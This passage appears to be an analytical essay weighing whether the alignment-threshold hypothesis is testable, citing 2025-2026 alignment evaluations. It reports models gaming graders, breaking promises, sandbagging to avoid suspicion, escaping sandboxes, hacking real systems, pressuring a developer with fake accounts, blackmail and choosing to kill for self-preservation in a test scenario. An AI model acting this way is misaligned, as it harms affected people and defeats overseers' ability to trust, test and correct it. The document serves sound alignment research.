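Kovarik's own best example was gravity as seen by people who had spent their whole lives in an underground bunker. They would notice that things fall down, but not that all objects attract each other. They would find Newton's theory needlessly strange and see no way to check it. A commenter pointed out that they could check it indoors, if they thought to, by repeating Henry Cavendish's experiment, which measured the tiny attraction between lead balls. Kovarik accepted that this spoiled his example if they already had Newton's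 theory. The example also shows that a hypothesis can seem untestable with present means because nobody has thought hard about how to test it.

Other hypotheses can be tested, but not before people have to act on them. Suppose a driver wants to take a lorry across a frozen lake that people have walked over all week. Driving across would show whether the ice can hold a lorry, but the driver needs to know beforehand. The walkers' safe crossings are compatible with either answer.

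The threshold hypothesis is testable in principle if it sets a definite upper limit on the threshold, since a superintelligence that stayed aligned would then refute it. How far present methods can test it depends on what experiments people think of. The serious worry is that no decisive result will arrive before developers have to decide whether to build a superintelligence.

A commenter in Kovarik's discussion argued that being unfalsifiable can't in general be evidence that a claim is false, because the claim's denial would be unfalsifiable too. This is true on Kokotajlo's definition but not on the standard one, under which "at least one swan isn't white" is unfalsifiable but its denial is falsifiable. Another commenter argued, more convincingly, that a claim isn't suspicious just because it is hard to check, but is potentially suspicious when somebody makes it with high confidence. Kovarik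 agreed, and also allowed that distrust of unfalsifiable claims is often a sensible defence against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking.

### What Soares would accept as contrary evidence

Soares raised the charge himself in a 2022 post, imagining a reader who asked whether he would keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence arrived that it is easy. He answered that he didn't intend to ignore contrary evidence, but was naming in advance some observations he wouldn't count as contrary, above all language models' good answers to moral questions. He hoped to refer back to the post when people crowed about such results and asked him to change his mind.

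This was fair, and it restricts him as well as his critics, because if good answers are no evidence at all, bad answers couldn't have supported him either.

Soares conceded that people who are sceptical now are liable to remain sceptical "until it's too late", because most of the advance evidence he expects is evidence that people have already seen. He called this property of his model inconvenient. In his follow-up, he complained about people who promised to take the problem seriously if language models turned out to be oddly bad at ethical questions, a result his model had never predicted.

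Soares thinks that people already have most of the evidence they will get for his hypothesis, including the way humans came to want things other than what evolution selected them for. So he isn't conceding that the hypothesis lacks evidence. But someone who finds the existing evidence weak can't expect much more, and for them Soares comes close to granting the charge's first premise.

His short list of things that might change his mind gives other people little they can use. He didn't say which capability thresholds an AI would have to pass without a sharp left turn, and he thinks a full superintelligence without one would come too late to shift his attention. The most usable item is a technical understanding of intelligence, which could in principle arrive before the threshold. His argument depends on there being no strong attractor for good goals, so other people could tell what sort of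 discovery would matter. But in the follow-up he estimated that, at the previous decade's pace, the research he considered most relevant would take a century to produce an understanding good enough to align an AI, though one that only showed him to be wrong might take less time.

The follow-up mentions another possibility, although Soares left it for "some other time". He and more optimistic researchers could each list ways of training AI with these dangers in mind. He could then explain why the methods on their list would fail, or find one that surprised him and change his mind. This exchange would depend on arguments rather than observations, and he would judge whether an argument succeeded.

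Soares's general pessimism is easier to test than the sharp left turn. He says he is pessimistic because hardly anyone is working on the part of alignment he considers central, not because alignment is extraordinarily hard. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent approaches to that part, he would start to think the odds might be favourable. Anyone can count such projects, and a large increase would make him expect disaster less, but it would not affect his claim that alignment fails by default.

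A commenter on Barnett's remarks objected that MIRI's researchers seemed to have grown more confident, so their theory must have been testable all along. They must have seen something that the theory made more likely, the commenter argued, and a different observation would have made them less confident. One reply was that people can also learn by reasoning, as mathematicians do, without new observations. Another commenter said he had updated because other people kept giving bad reasons for their beliefs and the flaws in their plans had become more visible. Both are legitimate ways to change one's mind. But flaws in other people's plans mainly support the forecast that nobody will solve the problem in time. They are much weaker evidence that alignment fails above a threshold.

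### Predicting the end but not the middle

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers the charge by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, because forecasts are usually less accurate for the more distant future.

Some outcomes can be predicted even when the steps leading to them can't. Commenters gave the example of an atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is only about one in a billion billion. They also mentioned that a human player can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but can predict that it will win. But another commenter pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before it hits. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months likewise had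 an estimate for the second month.

The analogies with the atom and the chess program give pessimists little support. Physicists trust the forecast about the atom because they have observed huge numbers of atoms decaying, and players trust Stockfish because it has won so many games, but there is no such record for superintelligences. Barnett also asked what the chess game is supposed to represent. Chess has two sides, a fixed way to win and a player trying to win. He saw no reason to assume that all AIs would be on one side and all humans on the other, or that an AI that "won" would kill everyone rather than just end up with more resources. An endpoint can be more predictable than the route to it, but anyone who relies on this has to show why it is true of AI.

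The commenter who used the asteroid analogy suggested a reasonable standard. Someone who knows what will happen later can't be expected to predict everything that happens before then, but they should usually be able to predict something specific to their theory. For example, an astronomer should know the asteroid's path even without knowing its colour.

For pessimists about alignment, the equivalent of the path is how training shapes a model's aims, which happens in every model, long before any critical threshold. If Soares is right, trained restraint should carry over to unfamiliar tasks less reliably than skill does, whereas if there is a strong attractor for good goals, it should carry over as reliably as skill does. Pessimists should be able to predict differences of this kind, though they don't have to predict that chatbots will openly plot against people.

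The two sides already argue about the aims of current models. Barnett and colleagues say that models' misbehaviour looks human, which counts against the theory that training produces alien drives. S.K. answers that GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals, which Claude Opus 4 shared, and that people struggle to explain it. One odd obsession is weak evidence, but the two sides could not have this dispute if the theory implied nothing about current models.

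The charge's first premise is therefore roughly true of ordinary good conduct, which both sides expect, but false of the wider theory meant to explain why alignment fails.

Yudkowsky has also questioned whether his ideas should be judged by bold predictions. The log of a 2021 discussion between Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky includes an earlier exchange between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo had asked for impressive advance predictions from Yudkowsky's theory of consequentialism, which concerns how capable systems choose actions for their consequences. Yudkowsky replied that this standard suits Newton's theory of gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune, but not probability theory, which is a tool for reasoning. He argued that nobody judges calculus by whether it produces a valuable object, and that people should instead ask how anyone knows that the real thing resembles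 the abstraction.

Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. He compared it with the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, whose supposed predictions an outsider has no way to check. He thought a full explanation would be best, but since this was hard to give, he asked for predictions instead, to help him "distinguish crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

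Ngo has the better argument about the sharp left turn. Yudkowsky is right that nobody needs to test arithmetic by experiment, but the claim that the capabilities of trained neural networks generalise further than their alignment is an empirical one, as the claim that Neptune existed was. It could be true or false, so people need evidence before they believe it.

### Whether the result must come too late

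The charge's second premise is that nobody can use a result from above the threshold. Whether that is true depends on where the threshold is. If the threshold is the point at which an AI would succeed in killing everyone, a failure above it would by definition leave nobody to learn from it. If the threshold is Byrnes's open-ended learning, or the general intelligence that chimpanzees lack, an AI might cross it, turn against its developers and lose. The developers would then have strong evidence for the hypothesis and time to act on it.

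Pessimists may answer that such failures will be rare. S.K. argues that AIs that don't know they could escape or take over might not try. But an AI can misjudge its chances, as people do, and an AI with shallow aims might do something obviously harmful without thinking about taking over. The second premise therefore holds for the worst failures, but not for every failure that would count as evidence.

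"Unfalsifiable" is an odd word for the hypothesis, even when it is applied to the worst failures. A superintelligence that stayed aligned would count strongly against the hypothesis, and everyone would be alive to see it. People might not survive a confirmation, which would also refute the optimists' claim that alignment will last. This doesn't make the pessimists' claim more likely to be true, and it certainly doesn't make building a superintelligence a sensible experiment. But it does mean that critics can't use the danger of the test as a reason to favour the optimists' claim.

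### Idle for forecasting and idle for action

The third premise conflates two ways a hypothesis can be idle. The threshold hypothesis is little help in predicting whether next year's chatbot will refuse to help with fraud. If the chatbot is well below the threshold, both sides expect it to refuse, and the optimists' explanation is simpler. Barnett is right that the hypothesis adds nothing for this purpose.

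Deciding what to build is different, because the two hypotheses disagree about what will happen next. The driver at the frozen lake has the same problem. The theory that the ice will break under a lorry is no help in predicting what will happen to walkers, yet it matters a great deal to the driver. A simple calculation shows how much. Let p be the chance that the ice breaks, L the loss if it does, C the cost of driving around the lake, and r the share of the danger that the detour removes. The detour is worthwhile if:

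p > C/(rL)

If breaking through the ice would cost $1 million and a $2,000 detour would remove all the danger, the driver should take the detour whenever the chance of the ice breaking is above 0.2%. If the detour crosses another frozen lake and removes only a hundredth of the danger, that chance has to be above 20% to justify the detour. The driver can decide in both cases without an observation that proves beforehand whether the ice will break.

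Barnett's reasoning in 2024 fits this pattern. A commenter asked why the risk, which he put below 20%, wasn't enough to make him want to stop AI research. He answered that he expected a pause to reduce the risk very little, and that AI would probably bring large benefits to people now alive, including lower mortality. In terms of the formula, he thinks r is small and C is large. He didn't say the hypothesis was idle. His reasons may be good ones for opposing a pause, but they concern how much a pause would help and what people would lose by it, and he would need neither if people could simply ignore a hypothesis they can't test in time.

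This doesn't mean that people should act on every frightening possibility. A colleague whom Haggstrom criticised had compared worrying about superintelligence with worrying that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Haggstrom replied that physicists had published strong arguments that this was very unlikely, and that nobody had done the same for superintelligence. He was right that the two cases differ, but the lack of a proof of safety only makes the probability of disaster uncertain, which is no reason to think it high.

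Soares also rejects the argument that the stakes are high enough to justify working on alignment even if the risk is tiny. He believes there is a very large chance that AGI will kill everyone. The calculation at the lake can justify precautions even if the probability is much lower than he thinks, but it doesn't support his estimate.

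## What tests on models of 2025 and 2026 can and cannot decide

Tests are useful here when the threshold hypothesis and its main rival, that alignment keeps pace with capability, make different results likely. The driver at the frozen lake could learn more by drilling a hole to measure the ice than by watching people walk across, because people can cross safely on both thick and thin ice. Developers and outside evaluators measured the alignment of many models in 2025 and 2026, but most of the results were likely under either hypothesis.

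### Trends from one model to the next

Anthropic runs some tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often a model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5, a model from June, did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

These figures count against early failure, the view that AIs misbehave badly at every level of capability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls Mythos 5.2 the world's most powerful model, yet it broke the rules less than a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. But optimists and Soares (in 2022) both expected this kind of improvement, so the likelihood ratio between their hypotheses is close to 1. The further drop from 3.3% to 3.1% is too small to count as a trend.

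OpenAI's progress has been less steady. Pachocki judged GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

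This episode shows how developers filter the evidence that reaches the public. Users will never have access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so its faults won't appear in the record of everyday use. Optimists can point out that OpenAI noticed the problem in time, and pessimists can answer that a company that had just produced a better-aligned model couldn't reliably produce another, but neither point has much to do with a critical threshold.

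Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a more complete count. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later discovered a fourth that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

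Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything real, so the four cases should be compared with the number of runs where it could have done so. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5's hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Claude was also the reviewer in the search of the 481 million transcripts, so anyone who suspects Claude models of covering for one another will give that search less weight.

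A more basic flaw is that comparing releases can't isolate the effect of capability on alignment, because developers also change their alignment training from one model to the next. Studies that follow a single training run come closer to isolating it.

### What a model learns from its grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want. It may instead learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. A reward-seeker behaves like a model with the intended aim whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so developers can't tell the two apart from good behaviour in ordinary training.

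Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to do so by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, proceeded as follows:

1. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
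2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might recognise that as a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted. Their measure of reward-seeking is a difference in log-odds. Let R₁ be how often the model does something when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and R₂ how often it does so when it believes the reverse. Then:

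gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the other party.

The researchers applied this method to four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from early to late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They first used harmless coding-style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws, which served as a control. When the documents set two of these other three against each other, the gap changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

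The team then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its coding task. When an early version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 40% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it did so 24% of the time. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap as defined above grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

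This result fits Soares's theory somewhat better than Garriga-Alonso's. Soares expects training to produce shallow drives, and a desire for a grader's approval is an obvious candidate. Garriga-Alonso thinks a little further training pushes models towards good goals, which would make it more surprising that a model's honesty came to depend so heavily on what a grader wanted. Suppose someone thinks a result like this is 70% likely if trained aims are shallow and 40% likely if they are good. The likelihood ratio is 1.75, which would raise a credence of 0.5 in shallow aims to 0.64.

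That rise is modest, and one can fairly object that these versions of o3 had no safety training, so nobody had yet given them the push that Garriga-Alonso describes. The result also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method has passed some checks. It usually identified the right party in models that the team had deliberately trained to please a particular one. It also measured an average swing towards the grader of 86 percentage points in a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, compared with 33 in the original model. In a second model with such training, the swing was 15 points, compared with 2 without it.

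The finding fits poorly with one part of Soares's argument, which leaves open what goal a capable system will serve. Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking a natural attractor, because following the grader is a good strategy under almost any scoring rule. If they are right, training tends to produce a predictable goal, though the wrong one, and developers know what to look for. Reward-seeking would also give the threshold hypothesis a more definite mechanism, because a reward-seeker should behave less well once its graders can no longer judge its work.

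In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues give a mathematical account of why traits spread in reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to the same subject. If answers become more common in proportion to their reward and nothing else changes, the equation reduces to:

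change in a trait's average level = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

For example, suppose that half of a model's answers flatter the user, and that flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.025 and the average reward is 0.55, so one round of training raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to about 55%. This happens even if the grader ignores flattery and rewards something that tends to come with it. The experimenters illustrated this with a toy system that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Traits positively correlated with that quality became more common and negatively correlated traits became less common, though the reward rule included neither.

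This mathematics is consistent with both sides' views. If honest answers tend to score better, honesty will spread in the same way as flattery. The dispute is therefore about which traits accompany reward in the tasks developers use, and whether this changes as the tasks become harder to grade. The prediction about variety is more useful because researchers could test it on small models. They could train some copies on a few kinds of task and others on many, with the same amount of computing, and compare how closely each copy follows its grader. If the copies with varied training follow it more closely, developers who broaden training to make models more general may be making their alignment shallower, much as Soares fears.

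### When models suspect a test

A model that follows its grader has good reason to behave well in any alignment test it notices. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

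In an example with invented failure rates, a cunning model misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, testers will see it misbehave in only 2%. A careless model that misbehaves in 3% of cases, whether or not it suspects a test, will look slightly worse. A failure rate of about 3%, like the one in Anthropic's sandbox, is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions than it would be for a model that rarely thought about tests.

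Testers could limit their analysis to the runs in which the model suspected nothing, but 500 runs would yield only about 20 of these. A model that misbehaved in 14% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 20 without a failure. If the model had suspected nothing in any of the 500 runs, its failure rate would have had to be as low as 0.6% to give it the same chance of getting through them all without a failure.

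The 96% figure isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 is hiding anything. A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it, and a well-meaning model of similar ability would presumably notice tests too. But awareness of being tested brings the likelihood ratio for good behaviour closer to 1, which makes that behaviour weaker evidence that the model is well-meaning.

Some models change their behaviour when they notice a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. They chose the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also cite Anthropic's account of an earlier Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious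 if anyone checks".

But a model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5, the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models.

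Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that attacks people after concluding on weak evidence that they aren't real could do the same outside a test. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test should count for less. Such an incident is evidence that the model's restraint was shallow, since it could recognise the harm and still cause it. It is much weaker evidence for a critical threshold, because a rival explanation, that training is imperfect but improving, also allows for such failures.

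Newer models have behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. An improvement that comes from training should carry over to real use, but critics can't treat one that comes from awareness of the test as a trend in what models are inclined to do.

### A deferral reply without the sharp left turn

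Developers have to judge risk despite these problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This claim rests partly on a projection from weaker models to stronger ones, because the report argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The report lists as limitations that models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes.

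METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already raised the second of these concerns. Evaluation awareness was its main point of disagreement with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which it reviewed in March (METR, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but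 the review appeared without redactions.

This is a form of the deferral reply, since the reviewers think the models are safe mainly because they are weak. But it doesn't depend on the sharp left turn, so someone can reject everything Soares believes about attractors and human evolution and still agree that Anthropic's evidence doesn't rule out misalignment.

METR's version is easier to defend because it claims less. If the threshold means the ability to cause a catastrophe, it supports the second step of the deferral reply, that current models are below the threshold. It also gives reasons to doubt that good behaviour so far shows much about a model's aims. But it doesn't predict that alignment will fail in stronger models, so a pessimist who cites METR still needs a separate argument for that.

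METR also relied on an assessment of what models can do, and their capabilities could change even if their behaviour stayed perfect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, METR again judged that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Crossing the early-warning threshold is far from being able to defeat humanity, but reassurance based on models' limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, whereas reassurance based on good evidence of alignment might not.

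### Alien drives and human drives

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident that they think look just like what their theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues quote the list. Four of them are Claude Opus 4's blackmail and malware, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, and the chatbots that drove some users to delusion and even suicide. In the fifth, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario constructed by Anthropic. In the sixth, the chatbot Grok became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".

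Barnett and colleagues answer that a theory of human drives fits the whole list better, since Hitler was a real person and extremely antisemitic. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares at one point seem to favour enhancing human intelligence, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

The list is poor evidence for alien drives, as they say, and also for human ones. Models learn to write and act from human text, so they will tend to pursue any aim in recognisably human ways, which makes human-looking misbehaviour likely on both theories. For example, a model that flatters users because it is fond of them may produce the same sentences as one that flatters them because flattery once raised its scores.

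The six cases also differ in how informative they are. Grok's remarks look like an imitation of a kind of person found in its training text, and reveal little about what Grok would do with more power. The killing took place in a constructed scenario, which the model might have treated as fiction. The cheating and the flattery are more informative, because training could have rewarded both. A person who cheats in an exam usually wants something else, such as a job, but a model's whole aim might be the passing grade. The late version of o3, which broke or kept its promise depending on what it thought the grader wanted, fits this description better than "alien" or "human".

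Yudkowsky and Soares also point to jailbreaks and other exotic inputs, which can make models behave in ways that don't look human at all. They treat this as a preview of how a smarter AI might act in an unfamiliar environment. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence's environment to select its inputs adversarially. That is a reasonable objection to using jailbreaks as a preview, because inputs designed to break a model are novel in an unusual way. But people do attack models in ordinary use, so developers can't ignore the failures.

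Whether drives become more dangerous as capability rises matters more to the threshold hypothesis than whether they are human or alien. None of the six incidents includes a comparison of a weaker and a stronger model under the same conditions. The incidents also come from a list of striking failures, with no count of how often models had the same opportunities to misbehave and did not.

### Tests that could separate the hypotheses

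The missing comparison is possible in principle. *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?*, a draft post, proposes a way to test whether current models are friendly partly because they generalise poorly and need long training to acquire each skill reliably. Researchers would first find proxies for the ability to generalise, such as extra training on code or chains of thought, and then test whether models that differ on those proxies respond differently to alignment training.

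A fuller version would give the same alignment training to a family of models that differ in capability, then measure how well each model's skills and restraint carry over to unfamiliar tasks. If Soares is right, restraint should fall behind skill as the models get more capable, whereas his critics would expect it to keep up. The draft also gives a reason to expect restraint to improve, which is that a more general model is better able to act appropriately in new situations.

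Suppose that skill carries over to 60% of new tasks in the weakest model and 90% in the strongest, while restraint carries over to 60% in the weakest and only 65% in the strongest. That would support Soares's mechanism long before anyone built a dangerous system. A rise in restraint to 90% would count against it. Neither result would do much to change the mind of a pessimist who expects the gap to open suddenly at some higher level of capability. But that expectation differs from the claim that competence steadily works against trained restraint, and it would need its own support.

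As the draft notes, much of this work would be hard to do outside the leading companies because they keep their training recipes secret. Outsiders could run smaller versions on openly available models, as Liu and colleagues did when they measured how training on one value affected others.

Both sides should also write down their predictions before the test, so that neither can claim afterwards to have expected whatever result came out. Suppose a pessimist gives an 80% chance that skill will grow faster than restraint, and an optimist gives 30%. If skill does grow faster, the odds of the pessimist's theory against the optimist's are multiplied by about 2.7. If it doesn't, they fall to about 0.29 of what they were.

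Claude's break-ins show what can happen without such a commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists a complaint that Anthropic told Congress to see them mainly as a consequence of the misconfiguration, and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real computers, but not why it broke into them. Anthropic could have specified beforehand what conduct in such a situation would count as misalignment. Mowshowitz similarly criticises the company's biology tests, asking what higher score would have triggered the next threshold. Pessimists have the same obligation, so those who cite Grok's antisemitism should be able to say which kinds of misbehaviour their theory doesn't predict.

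Measuring a model's internal activity could reduce the problem of models recognising tests. Højmark and colleagues summarise two such findings from Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes (simple programs that each read one kind of information from a model's internal activity) showed that the model distinguished environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

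The same intervention could test whether good behaviour depends on a belief that somebody is watching. Researchers would suppress the model's representation of graders and tests, then repeat the alignment tests. The model's behaviour should get worse if it depends on this belief and stay much the same otherwise. They would also need to suppress an unrelated representation to a similar degree, to check whether this kind of interference makes the model behave badly regardless of what is suppressed.

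These methods may not keep working. Højmark and colleagues worry that more capable models will notice implanted beliefs and suppress whatever would reveal their real preferences. Probes for hidden plans also wouldn't help with Bostrom's sincere but dangerous AI, which wants to make its sponsor happy and hasn't yet thought of doing so by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Researchers would have to find out what the model means by "happy", which is much harder than detecting that it is thinking about its grader.

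## When a claim that cannot be tested directly deserves high credence

Tests on current models can change a credence in the threshold hypothesis only a little, so most of that credence has to come from elsewhere. It can still be justified. People are rightly confident about many things that nobody has observed, because the claims follow from theories that have passed other tests. How confident they should be depends on how well the theory did in those tests and whether the claim applies the theory under similar conditions to those tested.

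### Three untested predictions

Astronomers are practically certain how the Sun will die, although nobody has watched it happen. In about 7 billion years, according to *The Solar System* (2024), the Sun's core will run out of hydrogen. The Sun will swell into a red giant and end as a white dwarf. *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited* (2008) describes the red-giant stage in detail, using a thoroughly tested computer model of how stars change. Astronomers can see other stars at each of these stages, so the prediction only applies a successful theory to one more star. They can predict much less about the Earth from the same theory, because the Sun may swallow it or push it outwards, depending on tidal effects that they understand less well.

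Predictions about the climate after a nuclear war have more mixed support. In the 1980s, scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and disrupt farming around the world for years. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews each step in the predicted sequence, from bombs starting fires to soot forming and rising, the climate cooling, crops failing and societies reacting. Soot that reaches the stratosphere can fairly clearly stay there for years, but how much soot modern cities would produce is much less certain, because past city fires may be poor guides to buildings made of different materials. The National Academies found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would behave, and warned that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes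 scientists as divided. The evidence justifies taking the warning seriously, but not being very sure how bad the effects would be.

Proton decay has even weaker support. Grand unified theories, which treat three of nature's forces as aspects of a single one, imply that protons might occasionally fall apart. In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026) looked for two kinds of decay in data from Super-Kamiokande, a 50,000-ton tank of water in Japan. If protons decayed in one of these ways after an average of 10³³ years, about 130 would have done so in the monitored water while the data were collected. The team found one candidate for each kind, no more than they expected from stray neutrinos. They concluded that the average lifetime is at least 7.2 × 10³³ years for one kind of decay and 4.5 × 10³³ for the other. *Search for proton decay into a single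 charged antilepton* (2026) reports no sign of two further kinds. Protons may still decay more slowly, but the theories that imply they decay are unconfirmed.

The prediction of a sharp left turn is closer to the prediction of proton decay than to that of the Sun's death. Researchers know a good deal about how training changes a network, but that knowledge doesn't imply that capabilities will outrun alignment above a threshold. That conclusion also depends on ideas about intelligence and goals that nobody has tested at the relevant capability level. Physicists can at least use grand unified theories to work out which particles to look for, whereas Soares's theory gives no rate or capability level at which to expect the failure.

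### Confirmation without direct evidence

Some physicists are very confident in theories that they can't yet test. The best-known case is string theory, a proposed single theory of all the forces, including gravity. The philosopher Richard Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that such confidence can be reasonable. He sets aside elegance and gut feeling, because people can't measure them or check that they go with success. He relies on three observations about the research itself:

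1. **No alternatives.** Scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and haven't found one.
2. **Success of similar theories.** Theories in the same field that met the same conditions have usually passed their tests.
3. **Unexpected explanatory reach.** A theory that scientists designed to solve one problem turns out to solve others too.

Each observation is more likely if few theories could fit the known facts. If only one theory could fit them, scientists would find no others, and that theory would have to solve every problem in its area. Scientists are also more likely to have already found the right theory if there are fewer possible ones. Dawid's best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. Almost all physicists trusted it before anyone detected the Higgs boson in 2012.

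Dawid doesn't think this kind of support has ever settled a question. He thinks none of the three observations is worth much alone, but two or three together can be. He also asks only whether a theory will fit all the data people could collect under certain conditions, such as energies up to a certain level. A theory can be reliable in that range and fail beyond it, much as an alignment method might work below the critical threshold and fail above it.

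Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved a theorem about the first observation. Let T be the claim that a theory fits all past and future observations, and let F be the fact that scientists have found no alternative. Then:

P(T given F) > P(T)

The proof assumes that having more alternatives never makes F or T more likely, and in some cases makes both less likely. It also assumes that F bears on T only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem is. The result holds for anyone who isn't certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

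The increase may be small, however. Suppose that a theory has a 20% chance of having no rivals and an 80% chance of having several. It is 90% likely to be right if it has none and 10% likely if it has several, so its starting credence is 26%. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that scientists would miss existing rivals 10% of the time if it is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard. If they search and find no rivals, the credence in the theory rises only to 37%, while the credence that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 77%.

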